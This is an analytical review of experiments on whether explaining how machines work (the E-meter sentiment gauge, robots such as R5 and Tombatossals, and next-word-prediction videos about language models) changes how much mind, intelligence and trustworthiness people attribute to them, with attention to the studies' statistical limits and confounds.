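Explainable AI methods show users why a system gave a particular output. The most relevant experiments used the E-meter, a gauge on a web page that moves towards red or green as someone types a description of an emotional experience. Participants read that the E-meter was an algorithm that assessed how positive or negative their writing was.

In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) programmed the first version of the gauge to move at random after every word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction, regardless of the writer's mood. Twelve people tried it, and their median rating of its accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Many tested it by typing happy or sad words. When it got their mood wrong, some made excuses for it, like the participant who wrote "I did not give it enough to work with".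 Three seemed to believe it could detect how they really felt behind what they had written.

A gauge that drifts randomly up or down will match many writers' moods by luck, so it can seem more accurate than it is, and the writers have no reason to suspect it. The study was a small pilot, and four of the participants were acquaintances of the researchers who tried successive drafts of the system. The study also does not report telling participants that the gauge was random. It therefore shows how easily people credit an "intelligent algorithm" with insight, but not whether they would stop once they knew it was random.

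The later E-meter did use a rule, based on 600 words. Each word had a positive or negative weight, which the researchers had calculated from 6,249 diary entries with mood ratings. When the user typed one of these words, the program added its weight to the total and moved the gauge. It ignored context, so it counted "I was not thrilled" as happy because of "thrilled". One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its weight, so users could see almost the whole algorithm as it ran.

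Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, compared the two versions with 41 people online, each of whom used only one. (The same data appear in Springer and Whittaker's *What Are You Hiding?* (2018).) Participants rated how positive their text was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, both from 1 to 7. The difference between these ratings, g, measures how far the system missed their expectations. The researchers then fitted a formula for perceived accuracy, also on a scale from 1 to 7:

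perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74g − 1.41c + 1.06gc

Here c is 1 if the user saw coloured words and 0 otherwise. When the gauge matched the user's own view (g = 0), the formula predicts a rating of 7.0 without colours and 5.6 with them. When it was three points off, the predictions are 1.8 and 3.5. Seeing the algorithm lowered people's opinion of the E-meter when the gauge was within about 1.3 points of their own view, and raised it when the gap was larger.

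Springer and Whittaker attribute this to what users need. Someone puzzled by a wrong result is reassured to see that the program is at least doing something sensible, while someone who is satisfied finds mistakes they would otherwise have missed. Another, simpler explanation is that the gauge mattered less to the ratings of people who saw the colours because they had a second thing to judge. The researchers note that the accuracy rating covered both the gauge and the coloured words. The exact numbers in the formula are also uncertain, because only 18 people saw the colours.

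### Seeing the rule afterwards

Springer and Whittaker also interviewed 12 students, and this part of their work is closer to the situation Weizenbaum described. Six of the students wrote with only the gauge visible, then clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" and saw the coloured words.

One of them had called the E-meter inaccurate and untrustworthy because the gauge didn't show what it was measuring. After the click, this student correctly explained that the program scored text word by word and ignored context, so it had rated "my best friend getting arrested" as positive because of "best friend". The student now knew that the rule was crude, but was less critical of the program because its mistake made sense.

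Another student supplied the paper's title, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart". The theory was that the E-meter just compared the number of positive words with the number of negative ones. The real rule was more complicated, because one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The student lost confidence because a guess about a simple mechanism had turned out to be wrong, so the remark isn't an example of Weizenbaum's crumbling magic, although it sounds like one.

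So neither student was first impressed by the program's intelligence and then disappointed by a simple rule. The interviews also provide quotations rather than ratings from before and after the click, so they can't show how often people changed their minds in either direction.

Accurate information about a mechanism can make it look faulty. The E-meter gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which puzzled several students because they thought the word should be neutral. The weight was justified, because people use "I" more when they are depressed or in a low mood. A person who thinks less of the program after seeing this weight has drawn the wrong conclusion from accurate information.

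*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) reports the best evidence that hiding the rule makes a program seem cleverer. Seventy-four people used both versions of the E-meter, half starting with each. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred that version and 37 preferred the plain gauge. About nine of those who preferred the gauge said they did so because they thought it considered the text as a whole. One thought it "takes into account everything you are writing".

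This was a mistake, since both versions used the same word weights. All of these people had also seen the coloured version, but they apparently took the plain gauge for a different and better program. This is a clear case of people crediting a system with more understanding because they can't see its rule, though the evidence comes from reasons that a few people volunteered in a survey about preferences.

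### Trust is not the same as attributed intelligence

Participants in the E-meter experiments were asked about accuracy and trustworthiness, but never directly about intelligence. This is typical of research on explanations. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, studied how transparency affects trust in a robot teammate. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* compares explanations from a robot that handles clothes, and finds that short ones given in real time score highest for perceived transparency. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026) tried to improve users' trust and sense of control by having one robot announce the progress of another that was fetching objects out of sight.

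These are useful things to measure, but they can change independently of how intelligent people think a system is. A bathroom scale is accurate and trustworthy, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. One E-meter user who complained about "not thrilled" pointed out that the program hadn't understood the sentence, but also wrote that it "did a good job on the whole".

Trust and perceived intelligence were also separate in the phone experiment with R5. Seventeen of the 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 without it, but the two groups rated its intelligence almost identically. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people that R5 had no camera or microphone to spy on them, which would be a reason for trust unrelated to intelligence. However, at least one app user still thought the robot was taking pictures.

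People may also have less need to trust a machine as they learn more about it. In their 2016 paper on trust and utility, Wortham and colleagues mention the argument that we need to trust a machine only when we can't see what it is doing. If so, someone who can follow every step might report less trust while relying on the machine just as much. Satisfaction has even less to do with how people judge the machine's mind. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which people were happier with their social media feed when they had controls that didn't affect it.

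Wortham and colleagues summarise a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds that bears more directly on attribution. Participants gave a more transparent robot less credit and blame, and gave more to the people involved. Gary's participants did much the same, though some also gave the robot credit for reasons unrelated to whether it had a mind.

### Weights, purposes and reasons

The display for R5 and the coloured words of the E-meter both showed an algorithm as it ran. The colours represented numerical weights, whereas R5's boxes had names such as "Sleep", "Protect Motors" and "Detect Human", which describe purposes, and animals also sleep and look. These names may be part of the reason people who saw the display said that R5 was thinking. If the boxes were labelled "Routine 1" to "Routine 6" instead, the display would still show the same pattern of choices.

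There are at least three ways to explain why R5 turned away from a wall. An engineer might say that an infrared reading passed a threshold and made the robot reverse and turn. The label "Emergency Avoid" gives the purpose of the movement. Someone might also say "it wanted to avoid the wall", which gives the robot's reason. The first explanation encourages people to take the design stance, while the third already describes the robot from the intentional stance.

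If people rate R5 as more capable of wanting things after reading the third explanation, they may only be repeating that explanation. The same problem arises when an explanation denies a capacity. Children who had heard that Nao couldn't think then said that it couldn't. A fair comparison of wordings would therefore include questions that none of the explanations answers, such as whether R5 will remember the wall tomorrow.

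People seem to find it natural to explain actions by giving reasons. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 adults in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three household robots: a one-armed Toyota machine, the small humanoid Nao or a very lifelike robot called Nadine. Each person wrote the explanations they would expect for ten actions, such as watering a plant. The researchers classified 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot as referring to mental capacities, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine.

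These percentages depend on a broad definition of a mental explanation. The researchers counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception, because the robot must have noticed it, and "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire. Someone could give either explanation for a machine they believed had no mind. The researchers also asked "Why did the robot do it?", which prompts people to give a purpose. Explanations that mentioned sensors or scanning counted as non-mental, and people gave these most often for the Toyota robot.

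Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned a feeling, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. The other mental explanations were about what the robot knew, perceived or was trying to achieve. If robots explained themselves the way these people expect, any effect would probably be on how much agency people attribute to them, with little effect on how much experience they attribute. Kopecka and Such suggest using less humanlike explanations for robots whose looks lead people to overestimate them, but they didn't test whether this works.

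## Explaining how language models work

The displays for R5 and the E-meter could show every choice because both programs were small. Nobody can follow the whole calculation behind a single word from ChatGPT, so people usually hear only that the program writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this explanation in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. The explanation barely changed how people rated language models' mental capacities, whereas a video presenting the models as companions raised the ratings.

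### What the usual explanation leaves out

The video that explained prediction used the unfinished sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The model first uses an operation called attention to find clues in the text, such as "summer" and "favorite". It then picks one of the most probable next words, perhaps "beach" or "mountains". Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers.

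A current chatbot does produce its text this way, but "predict" fits only the first stage of its training, when the model is trained on existing text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement. The model writes complete replies, each reply gets a score, and the training adjusts the model's numbers so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. After this stage, the model's probabilities depend on which replies earned high scores as well as on how a text would be likely to continue.

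This omission could affect how people see the machine. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) attributes the impression that chatbots have feelings partly to reinforcement for replies that people appreciated, so someone who has heard only about prediction is missing part of the reason a chatbot sounds warm. Learning about the later training might make the warmth seem less genuine. It might also make the model seem more purposeful, since a program trained to achieve something resembles an agent more than a program that continues a text does. The prediction video didn't mention this stage. Only the companion video mentioned human feedback, to explain how a model "develops the ability to show empathy and compassion".

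### Machines, tools and companions

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 adults in the United States who had no background in computer science and described their knowledge of AI as basic at most. They randomly assigned each person to one of three videos or to no video. The machine video explained next-word prediction, and the tool video suggested uses for language models and ways to get better answers. The companion video said that talking to a language model is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, such as reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

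People who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. An earlier paper on the same data, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), by Chen, Kim and colleagues, gives the averages for each group. It sorts the 40 capacities into body, heart and mind, the three components proposed by Weisman and colleagues.

| | No video | Machine | Tool | Companion |
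|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Heart | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Overall | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |

The overall figure is the average of the three categories. It is higher here than in the 2026 paper because that paper grouped the same 40 items differently, based on how participants' answers correlated. The older categories don't fit language models well. They count "having thoughts", "having intentions" and "being conscious" as body, along with hunger, and "doing computations" as heart.

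The companion video tells viewers outright that the models have mental qualities, and its last lines call them "social and intelligent beings". On the five rated capacities that the researchers identified as mentioned in the video, including intelligence and having a personality, its viewers gave ratings 0.99 points higher than people who saw no video. On the other 35 capacities, their ratings were 0.39 points higher. The children who heard that Nao couldn't think showed a similar pattern, with the largest differences on whatever the experimenter had just told them. But the companion video's viewers also gave higher ratings to capacities they hadn't heard about.

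The machine video describes a mechanism without claiming that language models can't think or feel. This makes it a better test of explanation alone than the experiment with Nao, which combined an explanation with that kind of claim.

Viewers of the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48 out of 7) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 versus 4.70).

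### How large a drop the experiment could have missed

All three videos included a section on how models learn from huge amounts of text. The tool video says that models "pick up on the statistical patterns in written language". If such facts lower ratings, they could have done so in both the machine and tool groups, and comparing those groups would hide the effect. The fairest comparison is therefore between the machine group and people who saw no video.

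On that comparison, people who watched the machine video gave overall ratings 0.09 points lower. Each group's average has a standard error of 0.07, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.28 points to a rise of 0.10. With about 117 people in each group, the standard errors imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 points. The largest plausible drop is therefore a little under 0.4 standard deviations, less than half the effect on thinking that Gary found for a hidden operator.

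The result is most certain for ratings of mind, which cover capacities such as knowing, remembering and having intelligence. The average rating was 4.58 without a video, so it could have fallen by more than three points. It fell by 0.04, and a drop of more than about a quarter of a point is unlikely. People who learned that a language model predicts words still thought it knew and remembered things. They had little reason to think otherwise, because the questions asked what language models are capable of, and explaining how a program answers questions doesn't suggest that it can't answer them.

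The result for the body ratings is less clear. They started at 1.63, only 0.63 points above the lowest possible score, and fell by 0.17. This drop could easily be due to chance, but it is more than a quarter of the largest possible drop. Since this category includes thoughts, intentions and consciousness, the experiment can't rule out that the explanation lowered these attributions in the few people who made them.

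The sample also included almost none of the people most likely to see a mind in a chatbot. Only 12 of the 470 participants had ever used Replika, an AI companion app. A study of whether an explanation can change such beliefs would do better to recruit people who already talk to an AI companion every day.

86% of the participants had used ChatGPT at least a few times. Many may already have heard that it predicts words and so learned little from the video. The experiment did not measure their opinions beforehand, so it can't separate people who learned something from those who didn't.

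The machine video may also have raised some ratings while lowering others. It tells viewers that a person would need thousands of years to read as much text as a model learns from, which is an impressive fact about a machine. It also explains attention by asking viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, listing the words they might have "paid attention" to, and adding that "Attention in LLMs works similarly". This technical explanation contains a mental word, as the labels on R5's drives did, and "paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities that participants then rated. The researchers checked whether the companion video still had an effect when they excluded the capacities it had mentioned, and a similar check would be useful for the machine video.

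Comparing the machine video with no video also has a weakness, because spending five minutes thinking about language models may make people more confident in their ratings whatever the video says. People who saw a video were more confident than people who saw none (4.95 against 4.47), although the average ratings hardly differed. A video of the same length about the history of chatbots that doesn't explain how they work would be a better control.

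### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people who used language models no more than about twice a week, this time asking about only ten capacities. The companion video again produced the highest ratings, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect of any video had changed in nine months.

With all groups combined, ratings of cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering were lower than in the first study (5.22 compared with 5.58 for the same items). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. However, the recruitment rules had also changed, from excluding people who said they knew a lot about AI to excluding people who used it often.

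The second study also tested whether the videos changed how people used a model's answers. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious system whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, independently of whether they were wrong. One reply said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the Jamaican government has "completely banned" diving there, then that licensed companies run trips to the site.

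Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. But viewers of the machine video distinguished more sharply between consistent and contradictory replies. They agreed with 87% of the consistent replies and 57% of the contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% among all participants. People who have learned that a model picks each word by probability may be less surprised by a contradiction and quicker to notice it. The explanation seems to have made people more careful about contradictions, even though it did not make language models seem less mentally capable.

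Being this careful wouldn't necessarily have given them more correct answers. Half of the contradictory replies had the right conclusion, so anyone who rejects replies that contradict themselves will sometimes reject a correct answer. Participants were also more likely to agree with Theta when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), probably because the questions had surprising answers.

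Working with Theta may have lowered participants' ratings of language models, although the explanation of prediction had not. Half of the participants rated language models before working with Theta and half afterwards. The average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before and 5.41 after among viewers of the companion video, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after among viewers of the tool video. These gaps are several times larger than the machine video's effect on the mind ratings in the first study. But the researchers had not planned this exact analysis in advance, and the difference across all four groups was not significant (p = 0.17). If the difference is real, people lower their opinion of a model's abilities more readily when they see it fail than when they learn how it works.

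### Teaching the public

Despite these results, explaining how chatbots work is still a common recommendation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, recommends AI literacy, which includes "recognizing how their outputs are produced". It adds a "central lesson" that fluent and socially appropriate replies do not demonstrate understanding, feelings, reliability or expertise.

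A course following this advice would teach a mechanism and also warn students not to infer understanding from a chatbot's fluent replies. The warning is milder than a denial that the model understands anything, because a fluent reply could fail to demonstrate understanding even if the model had some. But if students rate a chatbot lower after such a course, the warning alone may be the reason, though this hasn't been tested. The machine video explained the mechanism without the warning, and its viewers' ratings hardly changed.

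The second study by Chen and colleagues supports a different reason for teaching how chatbots work, which is that people can learn to check a chatbot's answers without changing their minds about whether it thinks. According to the review, AI literacy should help people judge what a system can reliably do, and viewers of the machine video did respond more sharply to contradictions.

Some teaching studies are difficult to interpret because they compare a technical explanation with a humanlike one. *In AI We Trust?*, a student project with 200 undergraduates, taught AI literacy in either technical or anthropomorphic language and measured the effects immediately and two weeks later. Its researchers predicted that technical language would reduce how much students anthropomorphised AI and that humanlike language would increase it. But a gap between the two groups wouldn't show that the technical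 lesson had reduced anything, because the humanlike lesson could have caused it. Chen and colleagues found such a gap between the machine and companion videos, and the comparison with no video shows that nearly all of it came from the companion video. The two-week delay is an improvement, since people may forget an explanation by the next time they use a chatbot.

Changing only the wording of information may have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants wrote about AI before and after reading texts that used either anthropomorphic or plain language. For texts about language models, the study found strong evidence that the two versions had the same effect on participants' use of humanlike terms. The data were about 18 times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one. Participants used more of these terms after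 reading about AI's dangers. The study also calls the evidence for this increase strong, but the corresponding ratio was only 2.7, which is weak by the usual convention.

That experiment counted words, so its result doesn't contradict the effect of the companion video. Writing that a model "learns" or "knows" is a choice of vocabulary, whereas the video told viewers that a model could understand and support them.

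Courses in which people use a chatbot may even increase anthropomorphism. Han surveyed 23 learners before and after a course in which they used ChatGPT for text mining, the computer analysis of large collections of text. After the course, they anthropomorphized ChatGPT more, trusted it more and were more concerned about privacy. The course was not designed to explain how language models work, and the study seems to have had no comparison group, so the increase in anthropomorphism may have come from using ChatGPT, from succeeding in the course or from answering the same questions twice. But many AI lessons let students try a chatbot, which could counteract any effect of explaining how it works.

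### What surveys of knowledge and use can show

Much of the remaining evidence comes from surveys that relate people's knowledge or use of AI to their opinions of it. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that most participants thought ChatGPT had at least some chance of being conscious, and that people who used it more often attributed more consciousness to it.

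This suggests that familiarity with a chatbot does not stop people from seeing a mind in it, but a person can use ChatGPT every day without learning the mechanism by which it chooses a word, much as Weizenbaum's secretary could watch him write ELIZA without learning its rules. Causation could also run the other way, since people who think a chatbot has feelings may enjoy talking to it more and so use it more.

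Experts know how language models work, and their views often differ from the public's. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) notes this difference for attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, which it distinguishes from attributions of intelligence. But the difference doesn't show that learning the mechanism changes people's views. AI researchers chose careers working with these systems, and their colleagues' opinions can influence what they are willing to say about machine consciousness. Some may have held the same views before they learned how a language model works.

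*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) comes closer to measuring knowledge of the mechanism. Participants took multiple-choice tests on AI and rated how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the fifth study, which had 1,000 participants, people rated AI as 0.13 points less magical on a seven-point scale, on average, for each additional question they answered correctly out of 17. Someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean would therefore rate AI as about 0.6 points less magical than someone who scored one standard deviation below it.

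This result fits Weizenbaum's remark that a program's magic crumbles once an observer understands it, but it doesn't show that perceived intelligence falls too. The same participants rated how capable AI is of seven tasks, including composing a song and driving a car, and each additional correct answer went with a capability rating 0.07 points higher. People who knew more about AI found it less magical but more competent, and competence is part of perceived intelligence.

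Tully and colleagues did not teach participants about AI in any of their seven studies. The seventh was a randomised experiment, but it varied the task. Some participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and others considered tasks such as checking facts. People who knew less about AI were keener to leave the first kind of task to it, while people who knew more were keener to leave it the second kind. The researchers explain that it is difficult to change people's AI literacy meaningfully in a short time, and they recommend testing whether literacy programmes have the effects their surveys suggest.

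They nevertheless warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because people who had just watched a video about how language models work liked the models more than people who had seen no video did. But one short video provides much less instruction than a course, and liking language models in general is different from wanting one to write an opinion piece.

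The link between knowing less about AI and finding it more magical may have other explanations. In the third study, people's scores on the AI test were correlated with their scores on a test of history, biology, geography and literature (r = 0.51), so the link could reflect general knowledge rather than knowledge of AI. Also, agreeing with any of the statements about magic counted as finding AI magical, and some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. If these people also do worse on knowledge tests, their answers would make low scorers appear to find AI more magical. This would fit another result from the fifth study, where people with lower test scores reported both more awe of AI and more fear of it.

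In the third study, people who knew less about AI said they had used AI products more often in the previous six months. The frequent users in Colombatto and Fleming's survey may therefore have known less about AI than the other respondents. If so, knowledge could partly explain the link between use and attributed consciousness, or use could partly explain the link between knowledge and attributed consciousness. Researchers would have to measure all three in the same people to find out.

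Loneliness or a wish for company might make someone both talk to a chatbot more often and be more ready to see a mind in it, whether or not they know how it picks its next word. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants answered questions about themselves on the first day, then rated a companion chatbot's humanlike qualities after one, two and three weeks. Their desire to connect socially and their general views of AI were central predictors of how much they anthropomorphised it. A model with six such predictors accounted for 35% of the differences between people in how much they did so.

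## Effects on attention, action and brain activity

Some researchers have tested whether learning how a machine works also changes responses that are harder to adjust than ratings, such as how fast someone presses a button or which brain areas become more active.

### Following a robot's gaze

People tend to shift their attention to wherever someone else is looking. Gaze cueing experiments measure this tendency:

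1. A face appears in the middle of a screen, looking straight ahead.
2. Its eyes turn to the left or right.
3. A fraction of a second later, a letter (F or T) appears on one side.
4. The participant presses a key to report which letter it is.

The eyes turn to the wrong side as often as the right one, so following them doesn't help. People still usually respond slightly faster when the letter appears where the face is looking. This difference in response time is called the cueing effect.

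In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) showed three groups of people the same photographs of a woman's face and the face of a robot called EDDIE, but gave each group different descriptions of them.

| Description of the two faces | Cueing effect, woman's face | Cueing effect, robot's face |
|---|---|---|
| A human and a robot | 14 ms | 5 ms |
| A human and a robot whose eyes a human controls | 14 ms | 15 ms |
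| A human-like mannequin and a robot | 4 ms | 4 ms |

When people thought the woman was a mannequin, her gaze shifted their attention no more than the robot's did. When they thought a human controlled the robot's eyes, its gaze shifted their attention as much as hers did. The difference between the last two groups is about one standard deviation, which is large, though it is only a hundredth of a second.

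In *Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information* (2014), Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues then gave both kinds of description to the same people. Twenty-eight volunteers attended two sessions on one day and saw only the robot's face. Before one session, they read that a computer was transferring a human's eye movements to the robot in real time, and before the other, that the eye movements were pre-programmed and followed a fixed template. In fact, the researchers had edited a photograph to shift the eyes.

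In the session where participants thought a human controlled the robot, they responded to a letter in 408 milliseconds when it appeared where the robot was looking and 411 when it appeared on the other side, a cueing effect of 3 milliseconds. In the session where they thought the robot's movements were pre-programmed, the times were 410 and 409, an effect of −1 millisecond. The difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028).

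Wykowska and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About 120 milliseconds after an object appears, the voltage over the back of the head reaches a peak called the P1, which tends to be higher if the person was already attending to the object's location. In the "human-controlled" session, the P1 averaged 1.48 microvolts for letters where the robot was looking and 1.27 for the others. In the "pre-programmed" session, it was lower for letters where the robot was looking, averaging 1.41 compared with 1.53 for the others. The researchers concluded that a belief with no bearing on the task can influence an early stage of vision.

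However, an early brain response doesn't show that the belief works automatically, because the robot's eyes moved 600 milliseconds before the letter appeared, long enough for someone to decide to look where a person is looking. But in the second experiment by Wiese and colleagues (the last two rows of the table), the delay was sometimes only 250 milliseconds, and the description had much the same effect, which makes a deliberate decision less likely.

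The evidence in the 2014 paper is also less consistent than its conclusion suggests. In its first experiment, which compared a human face with a robot face, the cueing effects differed in the number of errors but not reliably in response times. In the second, the reverse was true. Counting a difference in either measure as support makes it more likely that a chance result will be mistaken for a real effect. The paper does not report checking whether participants believed what they had read.

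Other studies, which didn't vary how the robot was described, disagree about whether a robot's gaze shifts attention as much as a human's. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots*, a review, describes one study in which two robots produced no cueing effect, though the study had only eight trials with a cue. In another, a Nao robot turning its head shifted attention as much as a human did. A clear cueing effect doesn't show that people see a mind in a robot, because arrows can also produce this effect, as *Can the robot "see" what I see?* points out.

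### What activity in the temporo-parietal junction may mean

Özdem, Wiese and colleagues (2017), in *Believing androids*, repeated the comparison between human control and pre-programming with participants in a brain scanner. As expected, participants responded more slowly when the robot had looked the wrong way, but this delay did not depend reliably on how the robot was described. The description's effect on response times was about 10 milliseconds in the first of the three studies, 4 in the second, and not reliable in the third. The three teams shared several members, so the studies are not independent replications.

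The description did make a difference to brain activity. When the robot looked the wrong way, activity increased in the temporo-parietal junction, the area above and behind the ear where two lobes of the brain meet. The increase was larger when participants thought a human controlled the eyes. (The paper's title mentions only the right side of the brain, but its abstract reports the effect on both sides.)

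Researchers often take activity in the temporo-parietal junction as a sign that someone is thinking about another person's mind. One reason is that, in a standard comparison, this area is more active when people read about a character's false belief than when they read about something physical that is out of date, such as an old photograph of a scene that has since changed. Both kinds of story require readers to keep track of something that doesn't match reality.

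However, the area is also active when people shift their attention to an unexpected place, as they must when the robot looks the wrong way. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, cite a proposal that the front part of the area (the supramarginal gyrus) is more involved in shifting attention and the part behind it (the angular gyrus) in thinking about people. Özdem and colleagues found their effect towards the front. Their participants may have been wondering why a person had looked the wrong way, or they may have followed a person's gaze more closely and had more trouble shifting their attention back.

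### A person added as well as a program removed

In all these experiments, participants given the "human-controlled" description are told both that the robot's eyes are not following a program and that a person is looking at something. They may then follow the robot's gaze because they are interested in what that person is looking at, without attributing anything to the robot.

Gary's participants thought Robovie was less able to think if a person controlled it, but in the gaze experiments people responded more to the robot when a human controlled it than when a program did. The two results are compatible if people follow the controller's gaze and also credit the controller with the thinking. In that case, a larger cueing effect doesn't show that people see more of a mind in the robot.

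Games for money have the same problem. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe research in which people cooperated less readily with a computer than with a person, and did not punish a computer's behaviour in a bargaining game. A player may have good reason to treat even a program that plays cleverly differently from a person, because only the person can benefit from money or suffer from losing it.

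Schellen and Wykowska argue that believing your partner is human implies adopting the intentional stance. Abu-Akel and colleagues object that Dennett meant the stance to apply to anything that behaves rationally, including a computer, and that it fits a human who merely follows a script no better than it fits a pocket calculator. They therefore varied the two things separately. Twenty-four students lay in a scanner and played rock, paper, scissors against four supposed opponents:

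- a professional player who was trying to win
- a person following a predetermined script
- an intelligent program, "AIRPS", that analysed the student's strategy
- a program following a predetermined script

Each student played 50 rounds against each opponent. In reality, a computer chose all the opponents' moves at random. When the researchers interviewed the students afterwards, none expressed doubt about the four opponents. By contrast, few of the people who played Connect 4 with QTrobot believed its announcement about an operator.

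Opponents who chose their own moves, whether human or computer, produced more activity than scripted ones in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain and in several other areas associated with thinking about minds. Human opponents, whether scripted or not, produced more activity than computers in two of these areas, including the right temporo-parietal junction. Both a person's presence and an opponent's free choice of moves can therefore increase activity there, so either could explain the result of the gaze experiment in the scanner.

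This is some of the best evidence that learning a machine follows a script changes more than what people say about it. The intelligent and scripted opponents were both computers, and the researchers found no sign that the script's effect in these brain areas depended on whether the opponent was human. But with only 24 students, they could have missed a moderate difference. They also used a looser statistical threshold for the game than for the stories about false beliefs, which makes false positives more likely.

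The activity may reflect what the students were trying to do more than what they believed about the program. They had to predict their opponent's next move, and it makes sense to ask what an opponent expects you to do if it analyses your play, but not if it follows a script. Students could have taken the intentional stance towards AIRPS because it seemed useful, as Dennett would expect, without thinking the program was conscious. We can't tell from the number of rounds they won whether this stance helped, because no strategy does better than another against random moves.

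Another study of gaze had a different confound. Pfeiffer and colleagues asked people whether a human or a computer was controlling an on-screen character, and found more activity in a brain area associated with reward when people thought it was a human. But according to *Human agency beliefs influence behaviour during virtual social interactions*, people tended to think this when they succeeded in getting the character to look where they were looking. That success could have been rewarding in itself, and may also have led them to think a human was in control.

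### Sharing a task with a robot

*When Humanoid Robots Become Human-Like Interaction Partners* (Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which people were told that a robot called Tombatossals either worked in a biologically inspired, human-like way or was a purely deterministic machine. The researchers then measured how much the robot's part in a shared task affected people's own responses.

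The task builds on the Simon effect. Suppose someone has to press a left button for a square and a right button for a diamond, whichever side of the screen the shape appears on. People respond faster when the shape is on the same side as the correct button. If they respond only to squares, with only the left button, the effect normally disappears. But if another person sits on the right and responds to the diamonds, the effect returns for both people. One explanation is that people automatically include their partner's actions in their own idea of the task, as if they were responsible for both buttons.

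Tombatossals had arms, a three-fingered hand and a head with cameras for eyes. It sat to the participant's right and pressed its button for diamonds. The shared effect appeared among people told that the robot worked in a humanlike way, but not among those told that it was a deterministic machine. Neither group learned how it really worked. An experimenter behind a panel heard a tone through headphones whenever it was the robot's turn and pressed a button to move its finger, according to *How deeply do we include robotic agents in the self?* (Stenzel, Chinellato and colleagues, 2013). This gave the robot humanlike response times, averaging 371 milliseconds, and it made occasional mistakes.

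The obvious interpretation is that people share a task only with something they think has a mind, but later work by members of the same team casts doubt on this. Stenzel, Dolk and colleagues (2014), in *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality*, describe what the two groups had heard. In the human-like version, a neural network in the robot's body decided when to respond, using images from its cameras. In the machine-like version, a separate computer sent it a fixed sequence of signals. The second description therefore also moved the cause of the button presses out of the robot. (By "agency" the paper means being the source of an action, not the capacity to think and plan.)

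To separate the two, the researchers replaced the robot with a person. In the first experiment, the partner either pressed the button or rested a finger on one that a computer moved. The shared effect was 16 milliseconds when the partner pressed the button and a non-significant 3 milliseconds when the computer moved it. In the next experiment, the partner wore an electrode cap and rested one finger below the moving part of the button. The researchers told half of the participants that the partner was controlling the button with brain signals, and told the others that a computer was controlling it.

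Participants in the brain-signal group agreed more than the other group that the partner was acting intentionally (2.3 against 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4). But neither group showed a reliable shared effect in response times, and the effect did not differ between the groups. For the effect to appear, participants apparently had to see that the partner was causing the button presses, not just be told about an intention.

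This result isn't conclusive. With 16 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 70% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the first experiment. The rating of 2.3 is also barely above the neutral midpoint, though in the first experiment a partner who visibly pressed the button was rated only 2.4.

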